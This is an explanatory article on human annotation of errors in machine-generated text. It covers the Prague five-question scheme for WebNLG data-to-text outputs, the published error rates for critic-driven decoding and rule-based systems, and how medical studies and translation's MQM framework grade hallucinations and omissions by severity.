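# How people annotate hallucinations, omissions, disfluencies and repetitions in generated text and rank system outputs

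## The task, the errors and a five-question annotation scheme

Natural language generation is the branch of computing concerned with programs that write text, such as weather reports from forecast tables or summaries of news articles. To find out which program writes better, researchers use automatic scores, many of which measure how closely an output resembles a text that a person wrote for the same input. An output can match that text in almost every word and still get the date wrong, so researchers also ask people to judge the outputs. Typically, a handful of annotators, often the researchers' colleagues, read about a hundred outputs per system and note which kinds of error each one contains. Sometimes they also rank the competing outputs from best to worst, without knowing which system wrote which.

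Mateusz Lango and Ondřej Dušek of Charles University in Prague used their scheme of five yes/no questions in 2023 and again in 2025. The first version also included a ranking. The scheme is small enough to examine in full.

### Facts in, sentences out

Lango and Dušek work on data-to-text generation, which means writing sentences that express given structured data. Their annotators read outputs for WebNLG, a dataset that Gardent, Shimorina and colleagues (2017) describe in *The WebNLG Challenge*. Each input is a set of one to seven facts from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and each fact has three parts: a subject, a relation and an object. One input holds these three facts:

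- John E Blaha | birth date | 1942-08-26
- John E Blaha | birthplace | San Antonio
- John E Blaha | occupation | fighter pilot

A correct output would be "John E Blaha, who worked as a fighter pilot, was born in San Antonio on 26 August 1942". The system doesn't choose which facts to include, only how to express them. It decides whether to name Blaha once or three times, whether one "born" can cover both the date and the place, and which verb to use with an occupation. Errors are easier to study here than in an essay because an annotator can check the sentence against a short list of facts, one by one.

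The 2017 dataset has 25,298 pairs of data and text, built on 9,674 distinct inputs from 15 categories such as astronauts, airports and food. Crowdworkers wrote the texts. According to the *WebNLG* dataset card on Hugging Face, they first wrote sentences for single facts, then joined these into sentences for two facts, and so on up to seven. Most inputs therefore have several reference sentences. The card describes their fluency as limited, which is another reason not to rely only on automatic comparison with the references.

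About half of the test inputs come from ten categories that also occur in the training data. The rest come from five that do not: athletes, artists, politicians, celestial bodies and means of transport. Gardent and colleagues counted 159 distinct relations in this unseen half, 108 of which never occur in the training or development data, so a system has to find words for relations such as "power type" without having seen an example. Systems do worse on the unseen categories, and a random sample of test inputs will contain many such cases.

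### Four kinds of error, and what counts as the truth

The source is the text that a system was supposed to express, which here is the list of facts. A hallucination is content in the output that the source does not support, and an omission is source content that the output should express but leaves out. The other two kinds of error concern the writing itself. A disfluency is a grammar error or a passage that is hard to read, and a repetition is the same information stated more than once.

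Other researchers classify errors in much the same way. Huidrom and Belz (2023), in *Towards a Consensus Taxonomy for Annotating Errors in Automatically Generated Text*, compared existing schemes and found almost complete agreement at the top level, where content errors divide into omission, addition and substitution. The Prague scheme has no separate category for substitution. If an output says Blaha was born in Houston, the annotator flags "Houston" as a hallucination because the data do not support it. The organisers of the WebNLG competitions have moved towards similar categories. *XQDT* (2026) reports that their 2020 human evaluation used 178 samples and five criteria (data correctness, coverage, relevance, structure and fluency), while their 2023 evaluation used 100 samples and covered omissions, additions, repetitions and fluency.

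Hallucination needs more care than the other three errors because people use the word in two senses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how its meaning changed. In early work on machine translation, it meant a translation unconnected to the source text. Summarisation researchers also judged output against the source. As language models became more capable and people began asking them questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover fluent statements that are untrue. The same sentence can be a hallucination in one sense and not in the other. For example, a passage might state that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives might answer that he is fictional and has no real address. Liu and colleagues point out that a summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts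 the passage, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

Faithfulness is whether a text is supported by its source, and factuality is whether it is true of the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had annotators judge one-sentence summaries of BBC articles on both counts. One article covered the race for London mayor without giving the year, and a system's summary added "2016". The year is correct but not in the source, so Maynez and colleagues call it a factual hallucination. A true answer can also contradict its source. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document in which the 2024 Olympics take place on Mars. A model that reads it and answers "Paris" is factually correct but unfaithful to the document.

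Maynez and colleagues thought that adding true information that is not in the source article is not an error, at least in summaries, where background knowledge can improve the text, but they acknowledged that the field had no consensus. In their data, more than 90% of the hallucinations that brought in material from outside the article were wrong. An annotator who rejects every unsupported addition will therefore reject few good ones, at least with systems of that generation.

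The strict reading has a further justification in data-to-text generation. Liu and colleagues define a hallucination as a claim that is false in a "reference world" that the evaluator has to specify, and they would mark a claim that nobody can check as unknown instead of false. For WebNLG, the evaluator must then decide how to treat a fact that the list neither contains nor contradicts. The Prague annotators in effect treat the list as the whole world, so they count anything not on it as unsupported, even if it is true. This convention is sensible for a system whose only job is to express a given list, and it spares the annotators from researching facts outside the list.

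### The 2023 study

Lango and Dušek (2023) introduced the scheme in *Critic-Driven Decoding for Mitigating Hallucinations in Data-to-text Generation*, where they compared six systems. One was BART, a small language model that they had fine-tuned on WebNLG. The other five were versions of it in which a second model, the "critic", checks at each new word whether the text so far still matches the data. They had already run automatic metrics over the whole test set and wanted to know whether human readers would see the same improvement.

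They drew 100 inputs from the test set and ran all six systems on each, which gave 600 outputs. Five experts in language processing annotated the outputs. The acknowledgements name three of them, and the paper's two authors may well have been the other two. The annotators did not know which system had written an output, and the order of the six outputs was reshuffled for every input. For each output, an annotator answered five yes/no questions. Each answer is an error flag, which records only whether an error of that kind is present anywhere in the output.

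| Flag | Lango and Dušek's gloss (2023) |
|---|---|
| Minor hallucination | "mostly typos in named entity names" |
| Major hallucination | "output containing fact(s) not supported by the data" |
| Omission | "missing information" |
| Disfluency | "grammar errors or hard-to-read text" |
| Repetition | "information mentioned twice" |

After the flags, the annotators ranked the six outputs for the input from best to worst, with ties allowed.

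That makes 3,000 yes/no answers, and apparently only one person gave each of them. To check how much the answers depended on the person, one annotator repeated the annotation for 60 outputs that a colleague had already done. Lango and Dušek then computed the chance-corrected agreement, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. It was high for omissions and close to 0 for disfluencies.

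### One ship, six outputs

The glosses are short, and it helps to see them at work. In an appendix Lango and Dušek print an input about a ship, the A-Rosa Luna:

- A-Rosa Luna | length | 125800.0 (millimetres)
- A-Rosa Luna | power type | MTU Friedrichshafen

In the reference sentence, the ship "is powered by a MTU Friedrichshafen engine and is 125.8 metres in length". From the same data, the paper's fine-tuned system produced "The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long and is powered by MTU Friedrichsburger". The length is right, but the end of the engine maker's name is wrong. The flag for minor hallucinations is meant to catch this kind of mistake.

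The form below contains that output and five invented ones. One of the five is correct, and the other four each have a single fault.

| Output | Minor hall. | Major hall. | Omission | Disfluency | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8 metres long and has an MTU Friedrichshafen engine. | no | no | no | no | no |
| The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8m long and is powered by MTU Friedrichsburger. | **yes** | no | no | no | no |
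| The A-Rosa Luna sails on the Rhône, is 125.8 metres long and has an MTU Friedrichshafen engine. | no | **yes** | no | no | no |
| The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8 metres long. | no | no | **yes** | no | no |
| The A-Rosa Luna length are 125.8 metres and it power from an MTU Friedrichshafen engine. | no | no | no | **yes** | no |
| The A-Rosa Luna is 125.8 metres long and has an MTU Friedrichshafen engine. Its length is 125.8 metres. | no | no | no | no | **yes** |

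The sentence about the Rhône is true, since the A-Rosa Luna is a river cruise ship that sails there. It still counts as a major hallucination because annotators check the text against the data, which don't mention a river. The made-up engine name is false but counts as only a minor hallucination, so the two grades don't correspond to whether a statement is true.

Accepting the correct sentence also takes some judgement, because it turns 125,800 millimetres into 125.8 metres and "power type" into "engine". No reasonable annotator would object to these changes, and Maynez and colleagues expressly exempt paraphrases and anything that a reader can infer from the source. It is less clear how much an annotator may infer. The two facts don't include that the A-Rosa Luna is a ship, so an annotator who took the gloss literally could flag an output that began "The ship A-Rosa Luna" as a major hallucination,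 even though the addition would be true and harmless and most readers would accept it.

Once the forms are complete, the researchers restore the system names and calculate each system's error rate for each flag, which is the share of its outputs marked yes for that flag. With 100 outputs per system, each output accounts for one percentage point.

### What the annotators found in 2023

Lango and Dušek trained the five critics on different mistakes, and the table names each critic by the mistakes it was trained on. All figures are percentages of the 100 outputs.

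| System | Minor hall. | Major hall. | Omission | Disfluency | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (BART without a critic) | 22 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| Critic trained on random wrong words | 21 | 30 | 20 | 17 | 4 |
| Critic trained on random words and whole sentences | 21 | 29 | 27 | 11 | 8 |
| Critic trained on the guesses of a general language model | 18 | 29 | 23 | 19 | 5 |
| Critic trained on the baseline's own guesses | 22 | 37 | 26 | 21 | 7 |
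| Critic trained on whole texts by the baseline | 20 | 37 | 26 | 18 | 7 |

The critics mainly reduced major hallucinations, which appeared in 40% of the baseline's outputs and 29 to 30% of the outputs from the three best variants. The gap widened on longer inputs. The critic trained on random wrong words reduced the rate by 10 percentage points overall, 15.3 points on inputs with at least three facts, and 20 points on inputs with at least five. It also had the best average rank, though by a small margin. Critics trained on the baseline's own mistakes hardly helped.

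The other error rates change much less. Minor hallucinations stay between 18 and 22% regardless of the critic. The variant trained on random words and whole sentences has almost half the baseline's disfluencies and slightly more omissions. A single "errors" score would hide these differences, which is the practical reason to ask five questions instead of one. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) also shows why it helps to separate types of error. One author checked 110 WebNLG outputs each from T5-large, an older fine-tuned model, and Nemotron-3-Ultra, a recent prompted one, and a second author reviewed the doubtful cases. They found faithfulness failures in 14 T5-large outputs and 9 Nemotron outputs, but contradictions of the data and corrupted names occurred in 10 of the T5-large outputs and none of Nemotron's.

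The rates in a row do not add up to the share of bad outputs, since one output can have several flags. The baseline's five figures sum to 115, so its 100 outputs have 115 flags and some have more than one. The table does not show how many outputs have no flag. The number could be anywhere from 0 to 60, and it would be 60 if every other flag fell on an output that already had a major hallucination.

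### The same questions in 2025

Two later papers from the same group reused the scheme. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025) had a large language model write thousands of small text-producing rules in Python, and compared the result with fine-tuned BART and with a language model prompted to write the sentences directly. Five experts answered the five questions for the three systems' outputs on 75 inputs (225 outputs in all), again blind and in shuffled order. Warczyński et al. state that a single annotator judged each output, which readers have to infer for the 2023 study. BART had major hallucinations in 33% of its outputs, the rule-based system in 13% and the prompted model in 7%.

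In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) had several language-model agents, in roles such as architect, engineer and tester, jointly write a complete program for each subject area. The finished program runs without a language model. For the human evaluation, they picked 100 random inputs from the WebNLG test set and compared three systems: fine-tuned BART, prompted Llama 3.3 70B, and the programs written by agents running on GPT-4.1. This gave 300 outputs in total.

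Six experts did the annotation this time. All were between 20 and 40 years old, had at least a master's degree in computer science and knew the field of text generation. Four were European and two Indian. They worked for the authors' institution, which did not pay them separately for the annotation. Their expertise helps them read carefully, but they were also colleagues of the people whose system they were judging, so blinding matters more than it would with strangers. Lango and Dušek do not mention blinding or shuffling in the 2025 paper, although they may have kept to their earlier practice. They also report no ranking.

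| System | Minor hall. | Major hall. | Omission | Disfluency | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 22 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| Prompted Llama 3.3 70B | 7 | 5 | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| Rule-based programs (GPT-4.1) | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 | 2 |

The annotators found no hallucinations, minor or major, in the 100 outputs of the rule-based programs. This is plausible because such a program mostly copies names and values from the data into sentence patterns, so it has little opportunity to misspell an engine maker's name. Lango and Dušek conclude that hallucinations are very rare, but warn that the system may still produce some. When they had Llama 3.3 judge the outputs for the entire test set, it flagged unsupported facts in 2.9% of the rule-based texts. An automatic judge also makes mistakes, so this does not show that the experts overlooked anything, but it is a reason not to generalise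 the two zeros beyond this sample.

BART's figures (22, 40, 25, 20 and 8) are identical to the 2023 baseline's in all five columns. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. If the two studies had drawn separate samples from a system with exactly these error rates, all five counts would match about twice in a million attempts, under the simplifying assumption that the columns are independent. Annotating the same 100 texts again would probably also have changed a number or two, given how little the 2023 annotators agreed about disfluencies.

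Most likely, then, Lango and Dušek reused the old annotations. BART's scores on BLEURT, an automatic metric, match after rounding, which suggests that the BART texts themselves are the same. The score is 0.128 in the 2023 paper and 0.1275 in the 2025 one, and on the unfamiliar categories it is −0.026 and −0.0261. The BLEU scores differ (45.09 against 43.52), but so do the METEOR scores, and by so much that the authors must have switched to another implementation of at least that metric. The group has also reused baseline measurements elsewhere. The running times of BART and the prompted Llama model in the 2025 paper match those of Warczyński and colleagues to the second, even though the Llama version had changed.

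Reusing annotations is reasonable, since they are expensive and the questions had hardly changed. If the 100 inputs are the same, the comparison between systems remains fair in its main design, but reuse would have consequences that a reader of the 2025 table cannot see. Only 200 of the 300 outputs would be newly annotated. Annotators would have judged BART two years earlier, next to five closely related models, and the other two systems next to different ones. This could affect the results because annotators can grow stricter or more lenient depending on what else they see. Nobody could have judged BART blind against the rule-based programs, which did not exist in 2023. If the new systems instead ran on a different set of 100 inputs, the table would compare results on easier and harder material, and readers could not tell which was which. Lango and Dušek do not say which is the case.

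The difference in major hallucinations, 40 against 0, will remain with different annotators, and probably with different inputs. For disfluencies, BART has 20, Llama 22 and the rule-based programs 19, so the comparison depends on one or two outputs, and annotators with a slightly different idea of what is hard to read could easily reverse it.

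## Telling minor hallucinations from major ones

Lango and Dušek separate minor from major hallucinations by the type of error. A misspelt name is minor, and a fact that isn't in the data is major. Their annotators never have to consider what harm an error would do, although the labels suggest a difference in seriousness. By contrast, doctors who check machine-written medical notes call an error major if it could change a patient's treatment, and people who evaluate translations consider how badly an error affects the reader. In HalOmi, a collection of annotated machine translations, the grade rises with the share of the text that is unrelated to the source. A reader therefore can't learn much from a rate of "major hallucinations" without knowing which criterion the annotators used.

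### Grading by form

Form is a sensible basis for telling minor hallucinations from major ones in WebNLG. Nobody acts on a sentence about the length of a river cruise ship, so it isn't useful to ask how much harm a wrong length would do.

Developers can also use the distinction as a hint about causes. A system that writes "MTU Friedrichsburger" has chosen the right fact but miscopied the name, while one that adds a river has included content from outside its input. The two faults may need different remedies, since the critics of 2023 helped mainly against major hallucinations.

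Minor and major hallucinations are hard to tell apart when a misspelling produces another real name. If a system writes that a politician was born in Australia instead of Austria, it has added only two letters but has also changed the fact. Numbers raise the same problem, since a ship's length given as 128.5 metres instead of 125.8 could be two swapped digits or an unsupported figure. The word "mostly" in the 2023 gloss for minor hallucinations allows cases other than misspelt names, and the 2025 wording gives such names only as an example. Major seems the better label for both errors because a reader cannot see that anything is wrong, but choosing minor would not break any published rule.

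### Grading by consequence

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, graded errors by how they could affect a patient. They had GPT-4, a large language model, write doctors' notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They counted a sentence in the note as a hallucination if nothing in the transcript supported it, and a clinically relevant sentence in the transcript as an omission if the note had no counterpart to it. They classed either error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected, and as minor otherwise.

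The study consisted of 18 experiments on 25 consultations each, which gave 450 notes. Between experiments, Asgari and colleagues mainly varied the prompt or the steps the model followed to write the note. They recruited 50 doctors and paid them £5 per note. The first doctors received individual tuition, and later ones took a short online course and had to answer a questionnaire correctly before starting. Two doctors reviewed each note sentence by sentence, using software that highlighted the closest matches in the transcript. If they disagreed, a senior clinician with more than 20 years' experience decided.

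| | Sentences checked | Sentences with an error | Major | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44%) | 107 (56%) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7%) | 1,426 (83.3%) |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. A hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission was (44% against 16.7%), but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. The real ratio could be lower, because several omitted sentences may concern the same information. Even so, a developer who wanted to remove as many major errors as possible might do better to start with the omissions.

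Asgari and colleagues publish examples with the reviewers' reasons. The reviewers graded an invented urgent referral to the emergency department as a major hallucination. They graded invented advice to rest and continue with Advil, a brand of ibuprofen, as minor. The same information can also matter more for one patient than for another. When a note on a patient with chest pain left out that the patient smoked two packs a day, the reviewers called the omission major because smoking is a risk factor for a heart attack. They called it minor when a note left out that a patient with asthma did not smoke.

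The overall rates combine results from good and bad configurations, so 1.47% is not the error rate of any particular system. Experiment 5, in which the model first extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list, accounts for 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Of the two best experiments, experiment 8 had one major hallucination and ten major omissions, and experiment 11 had two major hallucinations and no major omissions. In experiment 17, clinicians wrote the notes instead of the model.

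All the authors worked for Tortus AI when they wrote the paper, and the prompts in the first two experiments came from the company's product. The 50 doctors made the first judgements, but the company's senior clinicians settled the disagreements, and two of the authors reviewed all the annotations. This doesn't show that the grades are wrong, but it matters especially for severity, because a lenient decision between minor and major is much harder for an outsider to spot than a missed error.

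The company also compares its major errors with human errors that were not graded by severity. Asgari and colleagues write that they brought major errors below the rates reported for human note-takers, which they take from an earlier study as one error and four omissions per note. Experiment 8 had 0.4 major omissions per note, a tenth of the human figure. Counting minor omissions too, it had 84 in 25 notes, or about 3.4 per note, which removes most of the advantage. When members of the company's own clinical team wrote notes from transcripts, their notes had slightly more major hallucinations than experiment 8's and fewer omissions.

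Asgari and colleagues assessed the major errors a second time, combining how likely an error is with how bad its outcome would be. Outcomes have five levels, from "minor" to "catastrophic". On this scale, "major" covers the death of one patient, and "minor" covers a short-lived injury or an inconvenience. A hallucination that is major on the first scale because it could change the treatment can therefore be minor on the second if that change would only cause inconvenience.

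Nakano and Imura (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, changed the definition again when they applied the two grades to summaries that therapists at a hospital in Kyoto write when a patient leaves. They called an error major if the unedited statement could cause problems in managing the patient, including problems with rehabilitation planning or with the handover to colleagues. This seems a lower bar than a changed diagnosis or treatment. Nakano and Imura, both physical therapists, graded 11 summaries themselves and found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major. That is 53%, against 44% in the Tortus study, but the two studies defined major errors differently, so the percentages don't show which system makes the more dangerous errors.

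### Grading by effect on the reader

Translators have graded errors for much longer, and their best-known framework is Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). It combines a catalogue of error types, including hallucination by machine translation systems, with a method for turning annotated errors into a score. The organisers of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, have used MQM in their human evaluations since 2021. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the version that the MQM Council, a voluntary group of experts, now maintains. This version normally has four grades of severity.

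| Severity | When it applies | Penalty points |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | The change is a matter of preference, or the translator is not to blame for the error | 0 |
| Minor | The error has a limited effect on how usable, understandable or reliable the text is for its purpose | 1 |
| Major | The effect is serious, because the meaning changes significantly or because the error is in a highly visible or important place | 5 |
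| Critical | The error makes the whole text unfit for its purpose, or could cause serious physical, financial or reputational harm | 25 |

Like the medical definitions, these include consequences outside the text, but they also cover errors that only make the text hard to understand. The other schemes have no equivalent to the clause about visible places. A misspelt company name on the cover of an annual report can be major under this clause, even if every reader knows which company it is.

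To calculate a score, the evaluator multiplies the number of errors by the points for their severity and by a weight for their type, then adds up the results. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), part of an MQM tutorial, gives an example with three minor errors of one type (3 points), seven minor errors of another (7 points) and two major errors of a type that counts double (2 × 5 × 2 = 20 points), for a total of 30. In an example by Lommel and colleagues, a translation may have up to 10 points per 1,000 words, so a text with 30 points would need at least 3,000 words to pass.

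The points are a convention that varies between institutions. The European Parliament evaluates translations with 50 points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, so a major error counts as much as three minor ones, compared with five in MQM. Suppose one translation has four minor errors and another has one major error, all of equally weighted types. The first translation is better under MQM, with 4 penalty points against 5, but worse under the Parliament's system, with 200 against 150. Evaluators who agree on every error and its severity could still rank the translations differently if they use different points.

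The grades also depend on the purpose of the text. *Preliminary Stage*, another part of the tutorial, tells project managers that an error may be critical in one project and minor or neutral in another. Transius, a centre for legal and institutional translation at the University of Geneva, notes that punctuation errors usually have little effect but can be critical in a sensitive passage.

This flexibility is reasonable within a project, but it makes figures from different projects hard to compare. Smartling's *What is MQM*, a help page by a translation software company, uses the same four names and points as the MQM Council, but its definition of a major error includes text that sounds unnatural or departs from the customer's style guide. Many annotators using the Council's definition would call such errors minor.

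### The same five errors under each principle

An invented example makes it easier to see where the principles conflict. Imagine a program that turns the record of a consultation into a referral letter. According to the record, a doctor at Larkfield Surgery refers a patient with heart failure to Dr Brown, a cardiologist at St Thomas' Hospital in London, and prescribes 1.25 mg a day of bisoprolol, a drug that slows the heart. The letter contains five errors:

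- It spells the name of the surgery "Larkfeild".
- It addresses the cardiologist as "Dr Browne". A Dr Browne does work at the hospital, but as a dermatologist.
- It gives the dose as 12.5 mg.
- It adds that the hospital stands across the river from the Houses of Parliament, which is true.
- It ends with a paragraph about the patient's garden and holiday plans, although the conversation never touched on either.

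The table applies each definition as literally as possible.

| Error | Form (Prague) | Consequence (Asgari et al.) | Extent | Effect on the reader (MQM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larkfeild" | minor | minor | very small | minor |
| "Dr Browne" | minor | major | very small | major |
| 12.5 mg | major, or minor as a typo | major | very small | critical |
| Houses of Parliament | major | minor | small | minor |
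| Garden and holidays | major | minor | large | minor or major |

Only the misspelt surgery is trivial by every criterion. Extent and consequence conflict most sharply, since the misplaced decimal point is among the smallest errors in the letter and the most dangerous, while the longest error endangers nobody. Extent is more useful for identifying a complete breakdown of the system, as when a translation has no connection to its source.

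The true remark about the Houses of Parliament is a major hallucination in the Prague scheme and a minor one for a doctor. Both grades are defensible. Someone testing whether a program sticks to its data needs to know about every addition, and harmless additions may come from the same weakness as harmful ones. A hospital deciding whether its staff can rely on the letters will care much more about the dose.

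To grade an error like "Dr Browne" by its consequences, an annotator has to know the hospital's staff. Someone who has only the record sees an extra "e" and has no reason to suspect that Dr Browne is a different doctor. The annotator must also decide how much to rely on other people to catch the error, because a receptionist might notice that a dermatologist has received a letter about a patient with heart failure and forward it. Asgari and colleagues avoid this second problem by asking what could happen if nobody corrected the error, but the annotator still has to know the staff.

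### Reasonable inferences

All these definitions apply only after the annotator has decided that something is a hallucination. That decision is hardest when the source does not state something but an informed reader would infer it. The previous section gave a harmless example, calling the A-Rosa Luna a "ship". In medicine, such inferences make up a large part of a doctor's note.

Two examples from Asgari and colleagues show the problem. One note described a chronic cough as possibly made worse by smoking. The reviewer graded this as minor, commenting that the assessment was accurate but that nobody had made it explicitly. The same sentence appears again in the examples, labelled as an invented cause instead of an invented fact, so even the type of error was open to interpretation. Another note described chest pain as "possibly stress related", and this was graded as major because the doctor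 in the transcript had not linked the pain to stress. Both notes supply a cause that the doctor did not give. The different grades make sense, since a stress explanation might discourage a colleague from looking for heart disease, but they depend on medical judgement and not on comparing the note with the transcript.

Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in a larger study, *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*. GPT-4o summarised 31 phone calls in which doctors arranged to transfer patients with a suspected heart attack. Seven junior doctors, two for each call, rated the summaries from 1 to 5 on eight qualities. One quality was freedom from hallucinations, which Wrenn and colleagues defined as any information that a listener could not verify in the recording.

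This quality averaged 4.4, tied for the lowest of the eight, but the comments show that many of the deductions were for inferences the raters thought clinically valid. For example, the model inferred from blood pressure and similar readings that a patient was stable. In another case, the call mentioned confusion and a history of cirrhosis, and the summary gave a diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy, in which a failing liver impairs the brain. The raters also found several cases where the summary wrongly reported that a patient had received a drug, when the doctor had said only that it was ready or under consideration. Wrenn and colleagues suggest rating fabrications and valid inferences separately in future.

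Simply exempting the inferences would be a mistake. A doctor hearing about confusion and cirrhosis might well think of hepatic encephalopathy, but confusion has other causes, and the doctor on the phone had not made the diagnosis. If the diagnosis appears in a summary of the call, the receiving hospital may believe that a colleague has already examined the patient and reached it. The summary would then misrepresent the call even if the diagnosis was correct.

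Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality*, gave inferences their own category. They divided ten discharge reports from rehabilitation wards into phrases, compared each phrase with the clinical notes, and classed it as supported, a "deduction" that a clinician could reasonably make from the notes, or a hallucination. Of 1,190 phrases with clinical content, 849 (71.3%) were supported, 234 (19.7%) were deductions and 107 (9.0%) were hallucinations. With only two categories, supported and unsupported, the hallucination rate would have been 9.0% if deductions counted as supported and 28.7% if they counted as unsupported.

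Doctors wrote two of the ten reports. GPT-5.2 wrote the other eight by three methods: one prompt for the whole report, one prompt for each section, or two prompts for each section, the first to extract the information and the second to write it up. The last column below adds the deductions to the hallucinations.

| Written by | Reports | Phrases | Hallucinations | Hallucinations plus deductions |
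|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 2 | 297 | 22.6% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.2, one prompt | 3 | 252 | 6.3% | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2, one prompt per section | 3 | 488 | 1.4% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5.2, two prompts per section | 2 | 153 | 11.1% | 26.1% |

The method with two prompts per section has by far the most hallucinations of the three if deductions are acceptable, and narrowly the lowest rate if they are not, so the definition alone is enough to reverse the order. Two or three reports per row are far too few to say which method is better, and Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues call the analysis exploratory. The doctors' rate is probably high at least partly because they had met their patients and could write down things that never made it into the notes.

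Even with a separate category, annotators still have to decide which deductions are reasonable, and a specialist will accept some that a junior doctor would not. But labelling the doubtful phrases separately lets readers who want a stricter or more generous definition recalculate the hallucination rate.

### Whether to grade at all

The best argument for severity grades is that common errors are often harmless and can obscure the serious ones. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five language models 100 questions about orthodontics. There was no source document, so they used "hallucination" to mean a factual error. In 45 of the questions, they planted something that doesn't exist, such as an invented type of brace, to test whether the models would treat it as real.

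Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained some hallucination, most often a reference that an automatic search could not confirm. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained an error that could alter a treatment decision, such as detailed instructions for a procedure that does not exist. Reporting both figures shows readers that the models' references often could not be confirmed, without making the models seem useless for this purpose.

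Hallucination rates ranged from 73 to 100% across models, and rates of clinically consequential hallucinations from 10 to 16%. Allaf and Ozcan say the difference between models mostly vanishes once severity is taken into account. It does shrink in percentage points, from 27 to 6, but it grows in relative terms. The highest rate of consequential hallucinations is 1.6 times the lowest, compared with about 1.4 times for all hallucinations. With only 100 answers per model, 10% and 16% are too close to tell whether the models differ. Allaf and Ozcan also assigned most severity levels by rule, based on the category of the error, and stress that the rules are their own and that nobody has validated them.

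The main argument against grading is that it asks annotators for a second judgement, on which they often differ. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering* (2026), two radiologists and a senior trainee independently rated the likely clinical consequences of 572 wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as low, moderate or high severity. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.18, not far above the 0 expected from random ratings. The raters knew that every answer was wrong, so their disagreement came entirely from the grading. A multiple-choice answer lacks the details of a real patient, which may have made the task harder than grading an error in a note.

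Lommel and colleagues report that trained linguists also disagree about an error's severity, its type, and where it begins and ends. They write that "two linguists are bound to have three opinions on the same issue". They attribute this to the nature of language rather than to the annotators, and argue that evaluators tend to agree on the totals for larger samples. Using larger samples helps if the disagreements are random and cancel out, but not if one annotator is consistently stricter than another, because then every text that annotator receives will look worse.

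Researchers can avoid much of this by describing errors more precisely instead of grading them. In *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024) had annotators mark additions, omissions and repetitions in WebNLG outputs without grading their severity. They define an addition as something an editor could correct by deleting it, and an omission as something an editor could correct by inserting text. "MTU Friedrichsburger" is neither, because an editor would have to replace it. These definitions separate a garbled name from an invented river about as well as the Prague flags do, without implying that either is more serious. But they treat Austria and Australia the same way as the garbled name, and counting such cases would still require a category for wrong content.

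A description of this kind seems better for data-to-text research, where no particular reader will act on the text. In a hospital, the grades are worth the additional disagreement if the annotators know the field and the definition specifies the decision that an error might affect. Recording the error and the reason for its grade also helps. The reviewers in the Tortus study explained their labels in writing, so a reader can see that they graded the invented advice about Advil as minor, and can disagree.

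Readers who don't trust the line between minor and major hallucinations should also be able to merge the two grades. They can't do this by adding the two rates, because one output can have both Prague flags and would be counted twice. They need the annotators' answers for each output.

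## Marking omissions, disfluencies and repetitions

Annotators find hallucinations by checking whether the source supports the words in the output. Omissions don't appear in the output, so annotators have to start from the source and check whether each item in it reappears. They can find disfluencies, and most repetitions, by reading the output alone. Some repetitions need checking against the source, because the source sometimes repeats itself and the output has to do the same.

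### Finding omissions in the source

In data-to-text generation, the output should express every fact in the input. Suppose the input gives John E Blaha's occupation, birthplace and birth date, and a system writes "John E Blaha, a fighter pilot, was born in San Antonio". The annotator checks off the occupation and the birthplace and marks the birth date as omitted, without having to decide whether it matters.

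Huidrom's thesis, *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation* (2025), describes such a procedure in detail. It includes the study from the previous section in which annotators marked WebNLG errors without grading them. Fifteen annotators checked 30 outputs each. They began with omissions, checking every part of every fact in the input and marking whatever the output did not express. If a whole fact was missing, they marked its subject, relation and object separately, so dropping "ENAIRE | city | Madrid" counts as three omissions. Translation researchers also mark omissions in the source. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators highlight omissions only in the source and additions only in the translation.

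Annotators who check off facts still have to make some judgements about wording. Huidrom's instructions accept "plays for" as expressing the relation "youthclub", but not "youthteam". If a text uses "youthteam", the annotator has to mark "youthclub" as omitted and "youthteam" as added, although many readers would see no error.

A summary has to leave things out, so the annotator must judge which omissions matter. PolyTope, a scheme for summaries that Huidrom and Belz include in their comparison, defines an omission as a missing "key point". Careful annotators can disagree about which points are key, whereas in data-to-text generation a disagreement about an omission often means that one annotator overlooked something. PolyTope also treats additions differently, counting irrelevant material from the article as an "addition" error even though the article supports it.

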